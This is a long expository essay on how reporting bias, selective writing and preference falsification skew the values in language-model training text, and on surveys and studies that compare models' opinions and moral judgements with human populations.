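Studies of a text collection's composition can establish which languages, subjects and kinds of author it contains, and which of them a filter removes. Their strongest conclusions are about what is missing, because a model can't learn directly from a page that isn't in its training data. It may still learn about people whose own writing is absent by learning from what others wrote about them.

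A list of the documents in a training set does not show how much each one was used, because developers do not give every document the same weight. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reports that the model was trained on its Wikipedia text an average of 3.4 times but on its filtered Common Crawl text only 0.44 times, so training ended before most of those pages had been used. A Wikipedia article therefore had almost eight times the exposure of a web page of the same length.

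Views that appear equally often in training data may not influence a model equally, because the model can learn to predict a view without adopting it, and post-training can then strengthen or suppress that view. If 2% of a training set comes from people who think families should care for elderly relatives at home, the model may express that view 2% of the time, far more often, or only when a user asks it to speak as someone likely to hold it.

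## Which topics and attitudes people write down

Even a corpus that gave everyone an equal share of the text would misrepresent their values, because people choose what to write about. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) demonstrated this problem, called reporting bias, in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". People mentioned being late fifteen times as often as being on time, and winning a race six times as often as losing one.

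They also compared mentions of crashes with American transport statistics for 2006. The last column divides one by the other.

| Type of crash | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text covers more than one country and year, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. By that measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as much text as a car crash.

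Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why the things people write about don't match what is common in the world. Writers leave out what readers already know, which follows from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that people should say as much as necessary and no more. For example, an American will mention a pencil's color if it is blue but not if it is the usual yellow. Writers also prefer subjects that interest people, however rare those are. Similarly, Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that time.

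People also write about unsurprising things if they care about them, and ignore unusual things that don't matter to them. Reports on a Californian forest fire will count the homes destroyed but probably not the chipmunks killed. This difference is useful evidence about values because it shows that writers and readers care more about homes than chipmunks. Adjusting the record so that each subject appeared as often as it occurs in the world would remove that evidence.

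### Yellow bananas

Researchers have tested reporting bias most thoroughly on the colours of objects. For *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, then compared the answers with text. In Google's book data, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". On average, a colour word directly preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

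For the single-colour objects, the most frequent colour in the books matched people's answer only 44% of the time. The best of the period's small language models scored 43%. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material and size, and found that larger models were no more accurate. They also found that the most common colour for penguins in Wikipedia is blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

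But all of these models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger ones in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* and got very different results. After seeing five examples, the largest version of GPT-3 was right about 82% of the single-colour objects and the largest version of Google's PaLM about 81%. The smallest GPT-3 scored 20%. As the models grew, their answers moved closer to people's judgements, while their agreement with the word counts levelled off or fell.

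It is less clear how the large models did this. The researchers counted only colour words right next to the object's name, so the models may have learned the usual colours from longer passages. They may also have learned that a writer who says "most bananas" is describing the normal case. Either way, the test shows that a model can learn an ordinary fact from text that mostly mentions the exceptions.

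Most recent colour tests use models that also learn from images, and these models seem to make different errors. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) found that such models could place bananas and pumpkins on a colour chart close to where people put them, but some put apples and toads on the same patch of blue. Few people write about blue apples, so reporting bias is an unlikely explanation. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) still lists reporting bias as a difficulty for models that learn from text alone.

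### What captions leave out

Scale has helped less with some other omissions. Someone posting a photo from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, predicted that captions would rarely mention numbers, positions, what happened before or after, or what was absent. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in a collection of about two billion images really described where things were relative to each other.

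They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open model trained on such captions. More data and larger models barely improved its handling of negation and did not improve its handling of position or time. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help either. Closed commercial models, all from 2024, did much better on position, where several scored above 90%, but the best score on negation was 65%.

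Asking people directly worked better. Annotators captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2 captions used negation and 2 referred to earlier or later events. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention. The annotators already knew the missing information and supplied it when specifically asked. This is a good argument for asking people about their values instead of waiting for them to write those values down.

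### Unlikely events and unstated requirements

Reporting bias may also make it harder for models to separate the ordinary from the unusual. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair the model assigned a higher probability. The models scored between 93% and 98% when one sentence described an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". When one event was merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored between 74% and 84%, compared with 95% for people.

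One possible explanation, which Kauf and colleagues suggest but did not test directly, is that writers almost never describe impossible events but often describe unlikely ones, so a model that learns from text will treat unlikely events as more normal than they are. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found a different weakness. Many models gave a higher probability to a brake handing out a parking ticket than to an explorer doing so, presumably because brakes have more to do with cars. On the hardest pairs, all 35 models performed at or below chance, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

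A model's output probabilities can understate what it has learned, though. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in models' internal activity that separates probable, improbable and impossible events. They took pairs of sentences, subtracted a model's internal representation of one sentence from that of the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters, this direction sorted new sentences at least as well as the output probabilities did, and often much better.

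Current models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) opens with a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Some models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 1,145 questions with a similar hidden obstacle and gave them to 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. When the researchers asked about the obstacle without the distracting task, the models could often identify it.

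Wu and colleagues chose questions that made models fail, so their figures do not show how often this happens in normal use. Models with better general reasoning also resisted the traps better, so newer models may do better. But the same failure could affect values. Russell's household robot might say, when asked, that families don't eat their cats, but still cook the cat if a request mentioned only hungry children and an empty fridge.

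### From bananas to values

People may not write down an attitude that everyone already holds, just as they rarely write that bananas are yellow. Zhang and colleagues mention a standard example of a tacit assumption, that dogs have to be walked. This is partly a fact about dogs and partly a view about how to treat them. People who agree with it have little reason to say so, and are more likely to write about a neighbour who never walks his dog.

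People write far more about contested attitudes than uncontested ones. The Pew Research Center (2019), in *National Politics on Twitter*, found that 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the group's tweets that mentioned national politics. People who strongly disapproved of President Trump wrote a disproportionate share of these tweets. The other 90% had political views too, but a corpus of tweets would contain almost none of them. By the weighted version of Meng's formula, such concentrated output increases the error that any link between opinion and posting causes in estimates of the group's views.

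How strongly people feel about a subject also affects whether they write about it. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, examined more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms. On most platforms, most ratings were very positive, a smaller group were very negative, and few were in the middle. Their experiments and surveys confirmed that people with extreme opinions are more likely to write a review. A restaurant that most customers thought was fine could therefore have mostly very positive or very negative reviews.

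News is slanted towards the negative. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, studied tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Watson and colleagues (2024) found that social media users were nearly twice as likely to share links to negative articles. Editors who want readers therefore have a reason to publish bad news, and readers spread it further.

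This can distort current models' judgement. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) compared models' forecasts of territorial capture in the war in Ukraine with what happened. Without any news, the models overestimated the chance of capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points. English-language news raised this to 3.4 points. When the added context moved a forecast towards capture, it was the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. The bias accounted for only a small part of the models' total error, but it was consistent, as one would expect if reporters write about advances and ignore days when the front line doesn't move.

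Ordinary vocabulary leans positive, even though news leans negative. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, had native speakers of ten languages rate how happy words seemed, using about 10,000 common words from each language. In every language, positive words outnumbered negative ones. The two findings are compatible because a mostly positive vocabulary can still describe bad events, and because news is only one kind of writing. But no single adjustment for tone would suit a whole corpus.

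Word frequency may also affect models' judgements. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the reward models it tested gave higher scores to more common words, and that this was not fully explained by common words being more positive. The paper suggests that the preference may have carried over from pretraining. If so, a reward model might favour some values partly because people write about them more.

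### Silence and pretence

People leave some attitudes out of the written record because writing them down would bring shame or punishment. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) measured this kind of concealment in an online survey of Americans about sexuality. Some participants answered sensitive questions directly. Others saw a list of statements that included a sensitive one and reported only how many were true of them, which hid their answer to the sensitive one. The researchers could still estimate the share of people for whom it was true by comparing the average count with that of participants whose list omitted it.

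The hidden method raised the estimated share of people who were not heterosexual by 65% and the share who would disapprove of an openly gay manager by 67%. The participants were not a random sample of the country, but the result shows that shame can keep people on both sides of a dispute from speaking openly. A researcher who knows only that people find a subject embarrassing cannot tell in which direction the text is biased.

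People under pressure may also write the opposite of what they believe. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Kuran's best-known case is communist Eastern Europe, where people who disliked the government publicly supported it, which helped convince their neighbours that the support was real. After the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

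Misjudging what others think can give people a reason to hide their views, even without a dictatorship's police. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. The great majority privately supported women working outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. Supporters who underestimated this agreement had a reason to keep quiet or to sound more conservative than they were.

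### When 90% approval looks like 31%

A large majority can become a minority in the written record if its members write about their view less often than those who disagree. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 900 approve of a local practice and 100 disapprove. The people who approve see little reason to mention it, so only 1% of them write about it, compared with 20% of those who disapprove. If each writer produces one text, the record contains 9 approving texts and 20 disapproving ones.

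1. The town produces 9 approving texts and 20 disapproving ones.
2. Approving texts make up 9 out of 29, or 31%.
3. Dividing each count by its writing rate gives 9 / 0.01 = 900 people who approve and 20 / 0.20 = 100 who disapprove.
4. The corrected share is 900 out of 1,000, which is the true figure of 90%.

The correction works only if the analyst knows how much more likely opponents are to write than supporters. In this example, they are 20 times as likely. An analyst who guessed 5 times would estimate 69% approval, and one who guessed 40 times would estimate 95%. An analyst who assumed equal rates would report 31% and conclude that the town opposed the practice.

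Dividing by the writing rate also fails for attitudes that are too obvious to mention. If only one supporter in 10,000 wrote, the town would probably have no approving texts, and the estimated number of supporters would be zero. Pretence also distorts the estimate. If half of the 20 opponents who write are afraid and praise the practice instead, the town will have 19 approving texts and 10 disapproving ones. The same correction gives 97% approval, which makes the opposition look less than a third of its true size.

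### Recovering what nobody says

Readers routinely allow for reporting bias. They don't conclude that bananas are usually green after reading about a green one, so perhaps a model can also learn to allow for this bias.

Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that convey facts the writer doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" would not be worth saying unless trees usually had them. Gordon and Schubert used patterns of this kind to estimate how often people do ordinary things. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.

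The same clues exist for values. A man who writes "I'm sorry I missed your mother's funeral" shows that he thinks he should have gone, or at least that his reader thinks so. Gossip, excuses and insults also rely on many unstated rules. A model trained on millions of apologies could probably infer most of the duties that people apologise for neglecting. The large models' success with colours makes this more believable, since they also had to infer the normal case from text that emphasised exceptions.

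But readers also draw on experience outside the text. Most people who read about green bananas have seen yellow ones. Kauf and colleagues note that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the inadequate information in what sighted people say. Blind people learn many other visual concepts successfully, so language can convey a great deal about the visual world, but it seems to leave gaps where speakers assume that everyone can see.

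Inference from excuses is also limited because excuses show only the rule people expect others to apply. The apology for missing the funeral would read the same whether 90% of the town cared about funerals or 30% did and the rest pretended to. The Saudi men and the East Germans misjudged people in their own societies, and a model that had only East German newspapers from 1988 would have had even less to go on. It might have inferred that some people were pretending, especially if it also had Kuran's work, but not how many.

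### Why values are harder to check

Researchers could check the inference about bananas because a banana's colour does not depend on what anyone writes about it. Crowd workers have no reason to lie about the colour, and anyone who doubts them can look at a banana. Liu and colleagues could therefore count "yellow" as correct when the large models gave that answer.

It is much harder to establish whether a man in Riyadh approves of his wife having a job. A researcher can ask him, but his answer may depend on who is asking, as answers did in the Charleston interviews. His behaviour is also evidence, but he might forbid the job because he disapproves or because he fears his neighbours' opinion. He also may not have a settled view until somebody asks.

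Researchers can still partly check the written record against other methods. A secret ballot removes much of the pressure on a voter, and the list method hides individual answers. An anonymous survey protects people less than either of these but more than a signed letter to a newspaper does. If several such methods agree with each other but disagree with the text, the text is probably wrong. These checks work only for living people and only on questions that somebody thinks to ask.

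## Surveys that compare language models with populations

Surveys can also test whether language models have the same skews as the written record. Researchers ask a model questions that pollsters have already asked people, then calculate how much its answers differ from each group's.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls:

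1. They showed a model a question with lettered answers.
2. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter and rescaled these to add up to 100%.
3. They worked out what share of each group of people had chosen each answer.
4. They calculated the distance between the two sets of percentages and averaged the result over all the questions.

They used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least work needed to turn one set of percentages into the other, counting both how much has to move and how many steps it moves along the scale. For a question with N answers:

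alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Suppose 40% of people answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", and a model gives the same percentages in reverse order. Then W is 1 and the alignment is about 0.67. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally far from "a great deal".

On most topics, the nine models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. OpenAI's base model davinci had an alignment of 0.772 with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. Alignment with both groups was lower for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, but it fell much more for very conservative Americans (to 0.661) than for very liberal ones (to 0.711). All nine models matched widowed people, Mormons and people over 65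 poorly.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using one of Anthropic's models. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ greatly from American opinion. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy, while the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

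In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari and colleagues compared models' answers on psychological measures with data from many countries. They found that the models' answers were outliers and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, as Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) note in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*.

### The World Values Survey

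Many of these comparisons rely on the World Values Survey, an academic project that has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, surveyed random samples of 1,000 to 3,200 people in each country, whereas the written record comes from people who chose to write.

However, the survey covers only adults in private households, which leaves out people in prisons and old people's homes. In Lebanon, researchers drew the sample from a list of 810,000 of the country's 877,000 households. The missing households were in Beirut's southern suburbs and the former security zone in the south. The suburbs are mostly Shia, so leaving them out may have affected the results on religion. In South Korea, researchers left out Jeju Island, but it has less than 1% of the population, so the omission can hardly have changed the national figures.

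People may also hide their views from an interviewer. Participation in the World Values Survey is anonymous, but the survey keeps each household's address for quality control. Interviewers ask how much confidence people have in their government, and in some countries it would take courage to answer "none at all" to a stranger who knows the address.

Some survey respondents may not recognise the words in a question. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of Sri Lankan values, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation. A model calibrated to match such surveys would reproduce these errors.

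### An audit of personal advice

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested models on advice instead of survey questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in early 2026, advised imagined users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when their ageing parents need support.

Each model received each dilemma in three forms for every country except the United States: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, there was a single English version. The models gave 840 responses in total. (Jeripity Venkata counts seven languages, but the list of prompts includes nine.) Two other language models rated each response from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. Jeripity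 Venkata then subtracted a score for the country, taken from the World Values Survey.

On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. It was largest for Nigeria and negative only for Japan. The table shows four of the countries, with averages calculated from the audit's published figures.

| Country | Survey score | Average rating of the advice | Gap |
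|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.85 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

The advice to Nigerian and Japanese users differed by about 0.2 points, while the countries' survey scores differed by about 2. Nearly all of the contrast between Nigeria and Japan therefore comes from the survey scores, which have a serious fault.

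| Question | Jeripity Venkata's label | Subject in the survey's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender | Confidence in universities |

Only the label for question 6 is right, and eight of the ten dilemmas depend on the other four questions. The error seems to be in the data as well as the labels, because Germany and India have almost the same score for "divorce", which would be surprising if the question were about divorce. The audit therefore appears to have compared advice to a wife who wants to keep her job with her country's confidence in universities. That comparison produced the largest gap for any dilemma, +1.85. Jeripity Venkata had another model check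 which survey topic suited each dilemma, but that check could not reveal that the topics had the wrong question numbers.

The scale is also doubtful. Japan scores exactly 5 on two questions, which would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the same extreme answer. The calculation more likely stretched each scale to fit the range of national averages. If so, each gap is the difference between a rating of the advice itself and a country's position relative to other countries.

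The dilemmas also favour individualist answers, because most of the imagined users make clear what they want, as in "I do not want to give up my career", and their families want the opposite. A model that simply sided with the user would look individualist in every country.

The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey scores. They averaged above the midpoint of 3 for all ten countries, though only just for India, so the models adjusted their advice to the country but usually favoured the individual. But the models that rated the advice may also favour the individual. The audit is reasonable evidence that the three models favour personal autonomy, but it does not reliably show how far they are from Nigerian or Indian opinion.

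### Text by a people and text about them

Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to stereotypes. English-language media often portray Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, but many Japanese survey respondents were secular and did not want more respect for authority. If the models learned about Japan mainly from outsiders, they would give Japanese users advice suited to the stereotype.

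*Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study that used the correct survey questions, found a similar error. In it, text-davinci-003 answered open-ended questions as people of eight nationalities, and another program scored how traditional the answers were. The answers it gave as Japanese people were far more traditional than those of real Japanese people, and this error was the largest of the eight. However, the model's answers were too traditional for most of the countries, and the next largest error was for the Czech Republic, another very secular country. The error for Japan may therefore reflect a general tendency to portray people as traditional rather than a problem specific to Japan.

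In the clearest case, Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would answer a question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Among Russians surveyed, 42.1% had chosen "acceptable" and about 31% "unacceptable", roughly the same share as among Americans, so the model was not just exaggerating the majority view. Its explanation referred to traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christianity.

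Text by a people and text about them are likely to mislead in different ways, because outsiders write about what makes a people unusual, while insiders writing for each other leave out what their readers already know. A corpus could contain a great deal about Russia and very little by Russians, and counting the pages that mention Russia would not distinguish the two kinds of text.

Asking in the local language may not draw out what a people wrote themselves. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Most of that model's pretraining text was in English. In the 2026 audit, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, even though the prompts named the user's country in both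 languages.

Models can also portray countries as too similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of different countries with survey scores on six cultural dimensions. The descriptions all scored close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. A model might therefore exaggerate what is distinctive about Russians on one question and miss it on another.

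### More capable models and moral judgement

Larger models came closer to people's answers about the colours of bananas and carrots, but Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that larger models' moral judgements were further from people's. Kirgis gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a girl taking the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

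Most models rated cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more severely than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity less severely. This pattern is typical of American liberals. Almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the American average than its smaller ones.

Kirgis asked models how wrong each act was, not how wrong Americans would think it was. A capable model may therefore know more about Americans and still give answers less like theirs, because it can predict the public's answer to a moral question accurately and then give a different one.

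The study also compared models that differ in many ways besides capability. Newer models have usually had different post-training from older ones, and Kirgis could not determine which stage of training produced the differences. The human ratings came from a single survey published in 2015, and American opinion may have changed since.

### How much depends on the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Randomness, Not Representation* that these measurements are too unstable to show which culture a model resembles. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words. This often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

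Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and those in China above those in the United States. The original experiment made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues did the same, the model again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. A forced choice can exaggerate a tiny preference, and a neutral option can hide one, so neither result settles how the model would act if it had to choose. But the forced-choice result alone is weak evidence of a deep bias.

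Khan and colleagues do not consider such evaluations "fundamentally invalid", and later studies help to separate the more reliable findings from the less reliable ones. Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten questions used to place countries on a well-known map of cultural values. One axis of the map runs from survival values to self-expression, and Western countries tend to be towards the self-expression end. They reworded the instructions in 30 ways and calculated:

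noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. Yet all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half.

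These results are compatible because the "signal" in the ratio is how much models differ from each other, not how much they differ from people. If every model gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from what Nigerians say. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models by culture, but it does not rule out a lean shared by all the models.

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, also found a stable direction. They tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer and never writes text, with 24 survey questions in English and Arabic. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those it gave as an American than as a Saudi. The difference between its Saudi and American answers had the same direction under all eight formulations of the request. However, they tested only one model, an unusual one, and the comparison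 was partly between the model and its own portrayal of Saudis.

Refusals are another difficulty. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, one of Meta's Llama models refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer one about national pride, so they could not place either model on the map. This resembles non-response in a poll because the missing answers are not random. Cultures differ strongly on these subjects, and developers often train models to avoid them.

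A good average match can also be misleading. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with people in several countries. One Mistral model had an average squared difference from Americans of 0.022 when it reasoned before answering and the study sampled many answers. When the study took only the most probable wording each time, the difference was 0.188. For comparison, the difference between Germans and Iranians was 0.069.

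Libovický then examined which answers went together. People who want religion to play a larger role, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The Mistral model's best-matching answers had roughly the right averages but did not combine opinions the way real people do. The pattern of links between its answers differed more from the American pattern than any two national populations' patterns differed from each other.

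### From questionnaires to conversations

People seldom use a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so several researchers have tried more realistic tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In one experiment, the models chose which of two countries was better in some respect, such as having the more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons. The researchers also reworded the question for one of the models, which significantly altered its choices in only 10% of comparisons.

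A second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths, gifts of money and nuclear war. The models ranked these in nearly the same order whatever the task, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which they traded one outcome for another varied much more, and for the typical pair the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest. A finding that models prefer saving a life to receiving money is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much money they would give up to save one.

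All five models favoured richer countries more in the version with no task than they did on average, so a plain questionnaire may overstate how strongly they show that preference in other kinds of work.

Real conversations are harder to compare with surveys, because researchers rarely know what the users value. Jeripity Venkata cites an Anthropic analysis of about 308,000 conversations in which Claude emphasised personal autonomy. This fits the audit, but some of those users may have wanted that emphasis.

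*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) instead measured how conversations with language models affect people's values. Its 200 participants, in four groups of 50, completed a values questionnaire at several stages of an experiment in which people discussed dilemmas with the models. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. If such shifts last, future surveys of human values will partly measure the influence of the same models that researchers want to compare with people.

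### Three possible causes

A test can show a gap between a model and a population without showing its cause. Suppose a test finds that a model's advice is too individualist for most Nigerians. The model's pretraining text may contain too little by Nigerians. The text may be adequate, but the people who rated the model's answers in post-training may have preferred advice about personal freedom. Or the model may give Nigerians suitable advice in ordinary use, and the test may have used dilemmas in which the user had already taken the individualist side.

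Existing comparisons give conflicting evidence about how much post-training affects models' answers. The contrast between davinci and text-davinci-003 suggests that post-training moved OpenAI's models towards liberal opinion. But when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training with human feedback, they found no strong effect on whose opinions their model's answers resembled. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to give similar moral judgements, which could reflect the company's post-training or its choice of pretraining text.

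Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the Western lean, because three Chinese Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, also landed in the self-expression half of the map. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the explanation, that a model takes on the values of its main language. But Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English, which may have drawn on the English part of the Qwen models' training data. To isolate the effect of training text, researchers have to train models that differ only in that text and give them the same test.

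## Tracing a model's values to its training text

Researchers can compare a model's values with its training text only if they can see that text, so they mostly study smaller, open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) picked three whose training sets do not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

### Political content in open training sets

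The team took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each training set, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models classified them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting documents without political content as neutral. Of the three models studied, only OLMo 3 had open post-training data.

| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
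| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

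Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six sets, and by the widest margin in the post-training data, which contains less political text overall. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier recognised 89% of the right-leaning documents but only 81% of the left-leaning ones among hand-labelled documents from Dolma 3. However, the team counted documents rather than people, so a few prolific left-wing writers could produce the same ratio as a left-wing public.

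Ceron and colleagues then measured the text and the models on the same scale:

1. Another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policy positions, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on immigration.
2. The team scored each training set on each issue as (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing). With 300 supporting documents and 100 opposing ones, the score is 0.5.
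3. They had each model agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 versions of each prompt and repeating each version 30 times. They scored these answers from −1 to 1 as well.
4. They calculated the correlation between a model's eight scores and those of its training set.

The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a training set. It was already above 0.9 for OLMo 3's base model, so the match does not depend on post-training. The models' views were also weakest on law and order, the issue on which most of the training sets were closest to evenly divided.

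The average correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it seems. Each correlation uses only eight points, so the margins of error are wide. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of OLMo 3. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a model with views twice as strong as those in its data could still have a correlation of 1.

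A bigger problem is that the four pretraining sets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If Falcon 2's views correlate at 0.88 with its own training set, and that set correlates at 0.96 with OLMo 3's, then Falcon 2's correlation with OLMo 3's training set must be between 0.71 and 0.98. Falcon 2 could therefore match OLMo 3's training set better than its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link between training text and model views as associative, not causal. A much stronger test would use a training set that leaned the other way and check whether the model's views did too.

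### Matching answers to documents

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin et al., 2025) traced individual answers instead. The study had OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series, reason through moral problems, then searched its training data for exact phrases from its answers. For 26,382 answers in English, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining, 2.8% from post-training, and the rest from a stage in between. The pretraining figure is less impressive than it sounds, because pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's training text and would produce most of the matches anyway.

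Only about 3% of the text in the answers overlapped word for word with the matching documents, and the overlap was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgements, so the model was probably not copying its moral verdicts from particular pages. A shared phrase shows where some wording occurs, but the judgement may have come from elsewhere, and Farid and colleagues say their matches do not establish a cause.

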